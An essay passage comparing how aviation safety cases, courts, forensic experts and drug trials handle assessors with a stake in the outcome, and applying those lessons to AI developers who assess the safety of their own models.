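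BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two of the safety case's three phases. It was judging its own earlier work. As Hawker Siddeley, it had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, and as British Aerospace, it had made two dangerous modifications in the following two decades. BAE's analysis left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task properly and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

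The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, signed off BAE's work without reading its reports carefully. The team then completed the third phase itself and rated H73 "Tolerable" in that phase. The independent adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The air force personnel who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed.

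Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption gave them little reason to search hard for faults and made an unfinished analysis look like a formality. The part of the ministry responsible for supporting the aircraft was also under pressure to cut its costs by 20% in five years. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) also described a culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions.

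BAE's interest in defending its design and completing its contract explains only part of the failure. QinetiQ had not designed the aircraft, yet it approved the safety case without reading it. Its formal independence was useless because it did not check the case, and may have done harm by reassuring the ministry's team that someone else was checking.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to stop authors from assuming safety at the outset, and having them written in-house with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. "In-house" meant the armed services and their regulator, and explicitly not the manufacturers. In his statement *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority. An AI developer that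 sells access to its own model is both manufacturer and operator, so it has the day-to-day knowledge that Haddon-Cave wanted from the air force and the same motive as BAE to defend its design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation law lets the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegate much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees are called authorised representatives, and they act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays and manages them. The FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

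In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. The committee also found minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training.

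The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. In October 2019, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities had already found signs of undue pressure on these employees. Safety staff at an AI company are in a similar position when they assess a model their employer wants to launch, except that the authorised representatives had a formal duty to a regulator.

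### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that even a scrupulous author under no pressure can go wrong simply by trying to prove that a system is safe. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence that favours it and overlook or explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that several of her criticisms match what Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. According to research cited by Hobbs in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

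Leveson argues that because engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, a safety analysis adds most when it tries to show that the system is unsafe. In the Nimrod case, an author arguing for safety could cite 30 years of successful flying, while one arguing for danger would have asked how fuel might reach a pipe at 400 degrees, and could have cited fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to look for the easiest way to get dangerous help from it, instead of listing the dangerous-capability tests it failed.

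Buhl and colleagues' rule that a system is presumed unsafe until someone proves otherwise tells the reader how to judge the case, but the author is still trying to prove that the system is safe. Leveson advises trying to show that the system is unsafe, but developers who want to release a model can write a feeble argument against it and then refute it. The job should therefore go to people who gain something by succeeding, such as an opposing team inside the company. They will have a bias of their own, so someone else has to weigh their argument against the developer's.

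Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Others doubt that safety cases are more prone to this bias than other ways of certifying a system. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that safety cases lead regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin (2014), in a reply headed *NYTimes*, asked why, in that case, the engineers to whom the FAA delegates certification of civil aircraft did not suffer from the same bias "in spades".

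The 737 MAX crashes four years later made that question much less comfortable, though the inquiries mostly described pressure and withheld information rather than honest bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, offers a better defence. Its author knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to regulators who required safety cases and to civil aviation authorities who did not, and saw no systematic difference in how the assessors worked. This is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, and both groups of assessors could be biased.

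The same message does identify a bias in the rules themselves. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, lets engineers accept existing software for a new use if it has been "proven in use", and the message's author considers the requirements for this weak. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had seemed to be the same kind of proof.

### Independence that increases with the hazard

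Engineering standards deal with authors who have a stake in the result by requiring a more distant assessor as the possible harm grows. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* describes the four levels of independence used in ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars. At I0 and I1, the checker must be someone other than the author of the safety work. The check is recommended at I0 and compulsory at I1. At I2 the checker must come from a different team, and at I3 from outside the department that produced the work. The level depends on the type of check and on the hazard, which the standard grades from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. For the overall safety assessment, the standard requires I2 at grade C and I3 at grade D.

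IEC 61508 similarly requires more independence from assessors when a failure could do more harm. An independent person is enough to assess a system whose failure could cause only minor injury, but the assessor must come from an independent organisation if a failure could kill very many people. Between these extremes, an independent department may be enough, depending on factors such as how new or complex the design is. The standard was not written for general-purpose AI models, but if its scale applied to them, a developer could not assess its own model against Buhl and colleagues' top claim, which concerns events that kill at least 1,000 people.

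These levels measure how far the assessor is from the author within an organisation, and Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving cars, argues that this is not enough. He imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will receive a large bonus if the launch is on time and threatens to fire the assessor for refusing to approve it. Moving the assessor to another department would help only slightly, because everyone up to the chief executive may depend on the same launch. An assessor might also hold stock options worth millions that would become worthless if the company missed its deadline. The same problems arise at an AI developer whose safety and product departments report to one chief executive and whose employees all own shares.

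Koopman therefore counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are technically able to do the work and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion, beyond their duty to exercise sound professional judgement. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to this. It requires reviewers to disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis of their claim to competence, to have taken no part in developing the system, and to report through a sufficiently separate line of management. For systems on which lives depend, an outside body must also accredit the assessor's independence. QinetiQ would have satisfied a rule that required only a separate organisation, but a requirement that assessors show they are competent and adequately prepared might have caught its failure.

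Keeping assessors at a distance also achieves little if managers can ignore their findings. Koopman asks whether a negative assessment blocks a release, produces a compulsory list of repairs or is only advisory, and whether the assessors put it in writing. When a release requires a positive assessment, managers who want to launch on time have a reason to make the system pass, but also a reason to look for a lenient assessor. Koopman therefore insists on competence and freedom from incentives as well as a veto.

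## How courts treat experts who have a side

Courts can seldom insist on experts who have no incentive to favour one side, because each side usually finds, briefs and pays its own. Judges have long complained about this. In the 1870s Sir George Jessel, one of England's most senior judges, said that experts often saw themselves as "the paid agents of the person who employs them". The Supreme Court of Canada repeated his remark in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), the leading Canadian decision on partial experts. Courts still hear such experts, but under rules that AI developers and the readers of their safety reports mostly lack.

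### Advocates and witnesses

American lawyers usually may not argue a case at trial if they will have to testify in it. The ban comes from Model Rule 3.7, one of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which states adapt for their own use. The Oregon State Bar explains that a witness has to speak from personal knowledge while an advocate comments on evidence others have given, so jurors may not know whether a lawyer in both roles is testifying or arguing. The ban also protects the opposing side from unfairness, and the client from an advocate whose honest testimony might damage the case.

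An engineer who reports that a model failed 40 tests for dangerous capabilities is acting as a witness, but becomes an advocate when arguing that the model is therefore safe to release. A safety case usually presents the test results and the argument without separating them, and readers may give the argument some of the trust that only the results deserve.

The Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.7 Lawyer as Witness* lists three exceptions to the ban on a lawyer acting as both advocate and witness at a trial. A lawyer may take both roles if nobody contests the testimony, if it concerns the nature and value of the legal services in the case, or if disqualification would cause the client substantial hardship. Lawyers who rely on an exception must prove it applies, according to the ABA's *Exceptions to the Advocate-witness Rule* (2016). The client can't waive the ban because, according to the State Bar of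 Arizona's *ER 3.7 Lawyer as Witness*, it exists for the administration of justice and not for one client's benefit.

Lawyers disqualified under the advocate-witness rule lose only the role of advocate and can still testify, as the ABA's *Understanding the Advocate-witness Rule* (2016) explains. The court therefore keeps their evidence while another lawyer, often from the same firm, argues the case. The ABA's *Professional Responsibility in Litigation* (2016) suggests that lawyers and judges probably worry too much about the dual role, since a disqualified advocate can do plenty of other work on the case. The rule is better at preventing confusion than bias, because two partners in one firm both gain if their client wins. A developer could easily copy the rule by having its testers sign the results and someone else sign the argument for release, but both would still work for the same company.

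### The expert's duty to the court

Expert witnesses may give opinions as well as report facts, which makes their loyalty to a paying client more dangerous. English judges try to limit this loyalty by holding that an expert's first duty is to the court. The classic list of duties comes from a 1993 case about the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship whose insurers accused its owners of deliberately running it aground and setting it on fire. Mr Justice Cresswell believed the trial lasted 87 days partly because the experts had misunderstood their role. He wrote that expert evidence should be, and be seen to be, the expert's independent product, and that an expert should never act as an advocate. Experts should also say when a question is outside their field or when they have too little data for a firm opinion, and should tell the other side if they change their minds. The Court of Appeal later reversed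 his decision but endorsed the duties.

The Civil Procedure Rules for England and Wales now include the expert's duty to the court, which under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* overrides any obligation to the person who instructs or pays the expert. Every report must give the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, and end with a statement that the expert understands this duty and has complied with it. Under the accompanying practice direction, which the accountancy body ACCA reproduces in *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Practice Direction 35*, experts should consider all material facts, including any that might detract from their opinions.

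Some experts who help a litigant have no duty to the court. The Civil Justice Council's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) distinguishes expert witnesses from expert advisers, who help one party and prepare no evidence. If an adviser later agrees to give evidence, the guidance applies from then on. A consultant to an AI developer can also do both jobs, first suggesting how to strengthen a safety case and then publishing an opinion on it, but no similar rule takes effect when the second job begins.

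Declaring a duty does not guarantee that experts will follow it. *Expert evidence*, by the construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, describes how the English judge Mr Justice Fraser criticised one side's expert and warned of a "worrying trend" of experts breaching their duties.

### Excluding the evidence or discounting it

A court that learns of an expert's interest can refuse to hear the expert, or it can hear the evidence and give it less weight. In *White Burgess*, a company's shareholders sued their former auditors after a new accountancy firm's work led them to believe the auditors had made errors. They asked a partner in another office of the new firm for her opinion, and she concluded that the auditors had failed in their professional obligations. The auditors argued that she was not impartial, and the first judge struck out her evidence entirely. The appeal court ruled that this was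 wrong, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed.

The Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge must exclude experts who are unable or unwilling to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. The threshold is low, and experts can normally meet it by testifying that they accept this duty, unless the other side shows a realistic reason for concern. If it does, the party calling the expert must prove on the balance of probabilities that the expert is able and willing to comply. Even experts who meet the threshold may be of limited use, so the judge then weighs any remaining doubts against the value of the evidence.

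Courts will seldom exclude an expert just because one of the parties employs them. The court was more concerned about a direct financial interest in the result, a very close family tie, or a risk that the expert will face a professional liability claim if the court rejects the opinion. Experts who act as advocates are excluded. Earlier Canadian judges had excluded an expert who was the defence lawyer's father and another who would receive 40% of his pay only if his side won.

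The court's "acid test" of independence is whether the expert would have given the same opinion if the other side had hired them. The court decided that the mere appearance of bias was irrelevant to whether an expert may testify. This is more lenient than IESBA's code for accountants, which requires independence in appearance as well as in fact.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Factortame v Secretary of State for Transport* (2002) gives a practical reason for England's leniency toward experts who have a side. The judges thought if courts excluded every expert whom a reasonable observer might suspect of favouring one side, no employee could give expert evidence for an employer. They preferred experts with no interest in the result, but did not make this an automatic condition for admitting evidence. An expert's interest should be disclosed to the court as early as possible, and the judge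 should consider what alternatives would remain if the evidence were excluded.

The case concerned fishing companies that the British government had unlawfully shut out of British waters. They were nearly bankrupt and needed to prove how much they had lost, so the accountants Grant Thornton agreed to prepare their claims for 8% of the damages. The government argued that the arrangement was contrary to public policy. The Court of Appeal upheld the arrangement, partly because the companies had already won on liability and could not otherwise have afforded the work. Grant Thornton also had limited opportunity to inflate the claims, since both sides' specialists had worked openly on the computer model of lost catches and the companies' solicitors kept control of the litigation. The judges did criticise the lack of transparency about the fee, which the government's lawyers had discovered only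 by chance.

Grant Thornton hired independent experts to testify instead of testifying itself. The judges called this prudent, because a fee that depends on the result gives an expert witness a "highly undesirable" interest, and a court would consent to such a fee only in a very rare case. The government's own experts worked for another ministry and so had an obvious interest in the result, but nobody objected to their evidence. English courts therefore accept a salary from one side much more readily than a share of the winnings. A safety researcher on a fixed salary is in a similar position to the ministry's employees, but one who also holds shares that will rise when the model launches is closer to an expert paid by result.

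Lawyers still look for experts who will go unpaid if the client loses. A solicitors' letter asking for one appears in the Expert Witness Institute's *Bevan v Ministry of Defence*, which covers a 2025 case. According to the letter, the firm's other experts charged slightly more on their invoices to make up for those they had to write off.

Other courts are more lenient still. The Supreme Court of Canada notes that Australian judges generally treat an expert's partiality as a question of weight rather than admissibility, and that American federal courts let people testify as experts in their own cases. According to The Academy of Experts, a 2004 English decision lets professionals accused of negligence give an opinion on whether their own conduct was adequate, and their lack of objectivity affects only how persuasive they are. By these standards, a developer's assessment of its own model would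 be admissible nearly everywhere.

### Research done for the lawsuit

American courts can still consider an expert's motives when they decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to admit. The best-known example is the second *Daubert* decision, which the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court issued in 1995. Two boys with limb defects had sued Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. Judge Alex Kozinski accepted that payment alone does not disqualify experts, since few would testify for free. But he gave great weight to whether their opinions came from research they had done independently of the litigation. None of the boys' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before lawyers hired them to testify, and the court upheld judgment for the company.

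Experts without such earlier research could still show that other scientists had reviewed and published their work. If they couldn't, they had to explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an objective source, such as a learned treatise, to show that they had followed the scientific method.

Much of the evidence in a safety case would do badly on Kozinski's first question, because the developer produced it for a release decision. He made an exception for fields such as fingerprint identification, whose main use is in law enforcement. Developers could argue that tests for dangerous capabilities deserve a similar exception, since their main purpose is to inform decisions about AI systems. A test that someone else designed and published before the model existed would still be more convincing than one the developer designed in the month before launch.

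### Clinicians who both treat and testify

*On Wearing Two Hats*, a 1997 article by Larry Strasburger, Thomas Gutheil and Archie Brodsky, argues that psychotherapists should avoid acting as expert witnesses for their own patients whenever possible, even though a therapist who has treated someone for years may know that person better than any court-appointed examiner. Therapy depends on trust and on the therapist's willingness to see events from the patient's point of view, while a court needs someone who doubts that view and checks it against records and other people's accounts. The patient may also have spoken freely in therapy without expecting the therapist to repeat any of it in court, and testimony can ruin the treatment whether it helps or harms the patient's case.

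Stuart Greenberg and Daniel Shuman made a similar argument in the same year, in *Irreconcilable Conflict Between Therapeutic and Forensic Roles*. They listed ten differences between the roles, including who the client is, how critically the professional examines the client's statements, and whether the professional's attitude is supportive or detached. These differences would exist even if the therapist were completely honest and worked for free. In their view, a therapist can properly testify about what the patient reported, the diagnosis and the course of treatment, but should leave questions such as whether an accident caused the illness to an independent examiner.

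In *Westerhof v Gee Estate* (2015), an Ontario court held that certain treating practitioners can give opinions about a party's medical condition without following the formalities for expert reports, as Mondaq's *Guiding the Gatekeeper* explains. Strasburger and colleagues accepted that circumstances can force a clinician to both treat a person and testify as an expert. In a remote town with one psychiatrist, for example, the court may otherwise have no evidence.

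The engineers who build an AI model's safeguards are in some ways like treating clinicians. They can describe from experience what they built, what broke and how they fixed it, but if they also judge whether the result is safe enough, they are reviewing their own work. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist who cross-examines a patient may drive the patient away, while engineers can attack their own system without that risk.

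### The experiment on forensic experts

In American hearings on whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, experts for the state tend to see more danger than experts for the offender. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier study in which state experts gave much higher psychopathy scores than defence experts did. The gap might exist only because lawyers choose experts who already agree with them. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out that explanation, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*.

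*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) describes an experiment on experts who believed they were working for one side. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two methods of assessing offenders, in return for later scoring some case files at $100 each. Of the 118 who trained, 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer spent about 15 minutes with each of two groups, telling one half of the experts that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. The experts then scored the same real, anonymised cases, believing that a court would use the results. Only four guessed that the job was fake.

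One of the methods, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives a score from 0 to 40 and requires judgements about personality. On each of the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers compared every possible pairing of one expert from each side, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairings. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. A score of 30 is the usual danger mark, so a six-point difference can move someone across it.

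The other method, Static-99R, relies more on facts such as age and past convictions, and it showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Across the two methods, the largest effect size was 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores differed by 0.85 of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

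These experts had no stake in the outcome, no career with the client and only a short conversation with a lawyer. An AI developer's employees have far stronger ties, though this doesn't prove that their bias is stronger too. The researchers later sent the participants their scores so that they could compare them with others'. Public employees still thought private practitioners were more vulnerable to bias, older experts thought younger ones were, and younger experts thought experienced ones were. A developer's staff could therefore be wrong even if they sincerely say that the launch didn't influence their assessment.

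The experiment has important limits. It found the effect in only some experts, and the participants had volunteered in return for free training. They worked from files, with no interview and no cross-examination to prepare for. The experiment had no neutral group, so the results show a gap between the sides but not which side's judgments shifted or which side was closer to the truth. Short (2024) notes in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* that the psychological mechanism is still unclear.

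The quality of the evidence may also affect how much an expert's side matters. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a different study, in which experts judged a child witness's accuracy and a police interview. Allegiance sometimes influenced how the experts processed the evidence, and the researchers thought this was more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. That fits the difference between the two scoring methods, since in both studies the side mattered most where the experts had room for judgement.

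### What courts do about it

The traditional remedy for bias is cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions the expert in front of the judge or jury. The Supreme Court of Canada doubts that this is enough, because lawyers who don't know the field may struggle to expose a specialist's mistakes. Both sides can hire specialists to help, but Murrie says in UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* that the adversarial process sometimes distorts the truth it is supposed to reveal.

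English judges can order the parties to share a single joint expert. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, each side may instruct this expert but must send the other a copy of its instructions, and both are normally liable for the fee. This removes the incentive to please one client, but it also means there is no opposing expert to point out mistakes. American federal judges can appoint their own experts but rarely do.

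Another approach keeps the rival experts but makes them talk to each other. English judges can order them to meet and then write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. Some Australian courts use "hot tubs", in which experts for all sides must work through their differences together. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a forensic psychologist's blog post, recommends the practice. In the full version, called concurrent evidence, the experts also testify together and can question one another.

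There is little direct evidence on how well these remedies work. In *Expert Evidence*, the psychologist Kovera describes three studies of whether concurrent evidence reduces allegiance, helps jurors or changes how lawyers hire experts, but the data were still being analyzed when she wrote. Judges adopted most of these practices because they seemed sensible, so anyone who copies them for AI should be cautious about claiming benefits.

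Part 35 also leaves room for selective reporting. A party that doesn't disclose an expert's report normally can't use it at trial, but this doesn't penalise a party for withholding an unfavourable report. The rules do limit the search for a friendlier expert, because a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence and the judge can restrict that permission to a named person. An AI developer needs no such permission to commission a second opinion.

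### Safety reports without an opponent or a judge

Courts can reasonably admit experts who have a stake in the outcome because the opposing side has a reason to find their mistakes and a judge decides whom to believe. A safety report often goes first to executives who want to launch the model, and then to a public that can't question the people who wrote it or demand the underlying records. The courts' lenient rule that an expert's interest affects only the weight of the evidence offers less protection when nobody has the job of weighing it.

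Refusing to read developers' reports would be worse, though, because outsiders often know far less. Part 35 partly addresses this problem by letting a judge order a party to write down and hand over information that its opponent can't reasonably get. Regulators could do the same with developers if the law gave them the power.

Developers could adopt some courtroom practices without waiting for a law. Employees who write a safety case could state what their managers asked them to assess, by what date, and which subjects their managers told them to leave out. Nova Scotia's court rules, which the Supreme Court of Canada cites, require experts to include everything they consider relevant and to draw attention to anything that could reasonably lead to a different conclusion. If an outside assessor disagrees with the developer, the two could publish a joint statement of their differences, like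 the ones English judges order.

The Canadian acid test is harder to apply, because no one can observe what an author would have written for the other side. But a developer could run a version of Murrie's experiment on its own staff. It could give two groups the same test results, tell one group that they came from the company's next model and the other that they came from a rival's, and compare the risk ratings. The size of the gap would show how much the company's name on a model affects its staff's judgement.

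## How science handles researchers who test their own products

Drug companies and researchers with no stake in the product have both tested thousands of treatments, so reviewers can compare their results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pools 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Only four papers compared results on harms, too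 few to show a difference in either direction.

Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on random allocation, follow-up of patients and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checklists for judging a trial's quality do not capture the cause of the bias. They also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched the results less often than in other studies, so some of the bias comes from how studies are written up. They rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. An AI developer's report could likewise meet every item in a reporting standard and still be biased towards release.

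### Designers who evaluate their own work

The gap also appears where the author's stake is mostly professional. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, examined nine tools for predicting whether offenders or psychiatric patients will offend again, including the two from Murrie's experiment. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in studies co-written by a tool's designers and 3.08 in independent ones. If a tool flagged half of the people who did not offend, it would flag 86% of those who did at the ratio from the designers' studies and 75% at the ratio from the independent studies.

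Designers co-wrote the studies behind only 12 of the 104 samples, though, and the effect was no longer clear when the researchers counted moderate-risk people as low risk instead of high. The training of the people who scored the cases did not explain the gap.

An earlier review of three tools had also found better results when designers were among the authors. Two years later, designers of two of those tools published a reanalysis that found no real difference, but Singh and colleagues point out that it included no statistical test of that conclusion. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found no effect. Some of the research on whether designers are biased therefore involved people with a stake in the answer.

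The contrast is larger in crime prevention. A 2005 meta-analysis by Petrosino and Soydan covered 300 randomised experiments on programmes for offenders. *Effects of a Universal Parenting Program for Highly Adherent Parents* (Eisner, Nagin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the average benefit in those experiments was 0.40 of a standard deviation when the evaluators strongly influenced how the programme ran, and 0.02 when they had little influence. In education, *Average effect sizes in developer-commissioned and independent evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found substantially larger effects in studies that a programme's developers had carried out or commissioned than in independent ones.

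### Bias or better delivery

These comparisons don't prove bias, because developers may deliver their own programmes better than others do. The criminologist Manuel Eisner called this the "high fidelity" view and contrasted it with the "cynical" view that developers skew the analysis. Drug companies can similarly argue that they pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

Eisner's team in Zurich came close to a direct test of the high fidelity view. The city offered Triple P, a course for parents, to families at 28 primary schools, while 28 other schools served as controls. The licensed instructors who taught it estimated that they had covered 93% of the material. A meta-analysis of 55 earlier studies had found that the programme reduced children's behaviour problems by about 0.35 of a standard deviation. Eisner and colleagues looked only at parents who had completed the whole course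 and matched them with similar parents who had not taken it. They found no consistent effect on parenting or on children's behaviour, and teachers reported slightly worse behaviour, a marginally significant result. This counts against the high fidelity view, although the 93% estimate came from the instructors themselves, matching can't remove every difference between parents who finish a course and parents who don't, and most of the families did not need treatment in the first place.

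Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts’ Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, replied to Eisner with a case in which the developers found the smaller effect. They had spent years on trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims. Four trials in Canberra that they ran and analysed showed no average effect on reconvictions. Eight trials that others analysed showed a reduction of 0.19 of a standard deviation. Sherman and Strang argue that some developers try especially hard to find harm, while some independent evaluators want to take a "scalp". The trials took place in three countries with different offenders and police forces, so they can't show which of these motives was at work.

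Seven of those eight trials took place in England, where Sherman and Strang ran the programme and a team under Joanna Shapland evaluated it. When the government asked for comments on Shapland's draft, Sherman suggested counting how many times each offender was reconvicted, as well as whether they were reconvicted at all. Shapland added the count, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions and a statistically significant pattern across the trials. The suggestion may have been sound, since a count uses more of the data, but Sherman had developed the programme and proposed the measure after seeing the draft results, and it favoured his programme. If the two teams had written down their measures before the trials began, there would be no reason to question his motive.

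A cleaner experiment would vary who delivers a programme separately from who evaluates it. If results are good whenever the developer delivers the programme, no matter who evaluates it, then the high fidelity view is right, and developers get better results because they deliver the programme more faithfully. If results are good only when the developer evaluates the programme, the cause is bias.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same antidepressants and antipsychotics against the same rivals but had different funders. This rules out the defence that companies simply back better products. Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them, compared with one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49%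 more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker comparison drugs, but her method removes both influences. Trial length, doses and patient types explained almost none of the remaining gap, although she could not observe every design choice. Selective publication, which is the problem of unseen tests from the earlier arithmetic, explained much more. Sponsors' trials were much more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, while this link was weak for other trials. She roughly estimates that the gap would shrink by about 90% if there were three unpublished trials for every trial in her sample.

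Tests for dangerous AI capabilities also help separate the two explanations, skill and self-interest. A developer with more skill than outsiders at getting the most out of its own model should find more dangerous abilities than they do, while self-interest would lead it to find fewer. If its tests regularly find fewer, greater skill can't be the reason. The high fidelity defence is more plausible for tests of safeguards, since an outsider may set up a filter wrongly and then report that it doesn't work.

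### How drug approval works with an interested author

Drug regulators let the company that will profit from a drug design the trials, pay for them and argue for approval. An average late-stage trial costs $35 million, according to Oostrom, and industry funds an estimated 70% of trials. Few others would pay that much to test someone else's product. At each stage, regulators try to restrict how the company can use its position.

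The first restriction is the protocol, in which the company states, before enrolling patients, whom it will treat, for how long and which result will count as success. The company enters the trial in a public registry, so outsiders can later see that it took place even if the results are never published. Registering the protocol also makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and present the best one as the original goal. It does not stop the company from choosing a bad goal or a weak comparison drug.

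During the trial, random allocation prevents the company's doctors from giving the drug to the healthiest patients, and blinding prevents them from giving more generous ratings to patients who received it.

Large trials often also have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. They see each group's results as they accumulate, but the company does not. Without such a committee, a company could check its results repeatedly and stop when they happened to favor its product. If a drug has no effect, checking at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test will produce a "significant" result about 14% of the time. The committee therefore uses stricter thresholds for early looks, fixed in advance. It also watches for harm. In December 2006, the committee for Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, counted 82 deaths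 among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended development of the drug. Such a committee usually only advises, and the company generally appoints and pays its members, but a company that ignored a warning about deaths would have to explain its decision to the regulator.

After the trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask for individual patient records and have its own statisticians repeat the analysis. In 2000 the makers of the painkiller Celebrex published only six months of results from longer trials. The FDA had the complete data, which did not support the published claim that the drug caused fewer serious ulcers.

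A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the versions in journals, and it shows how much better informed the regulator can be than the public. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies had published all but one of these. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in journals and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, when about half of all the trials had. The companies had the same stake in both sets of documents, but they had much less freedom over what went into the FDA's.

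### Whether registration works

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was significantly smaller after that year. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the evidence for this was weaker. She can't say how much of the improvement registration caused, because attitudes to openness were also shifting and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring companies to report the results of many trials.

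In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported a more striking change in 55 large heart disease trials funded by an American public institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard for these trials, only two had. The funder had nothing to sell, so registration seems to limit bias from ordinary scientific ambition as well as from commercial interest. Better routine care for heart patients may also explain part of the drop, because it left new treatments less room to help.

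Registration still leaves many results missing when nobody enforces reporting. Oostrom identified 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, and found results for only 23% of them in the large meta-analysis she used. Estimates put compliance with the American reporting law below 50%, and by 2020 the government had never fined anyone for breaking it. The registry did at least let researchers count the missing results.

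### When the author hopes to find nothing

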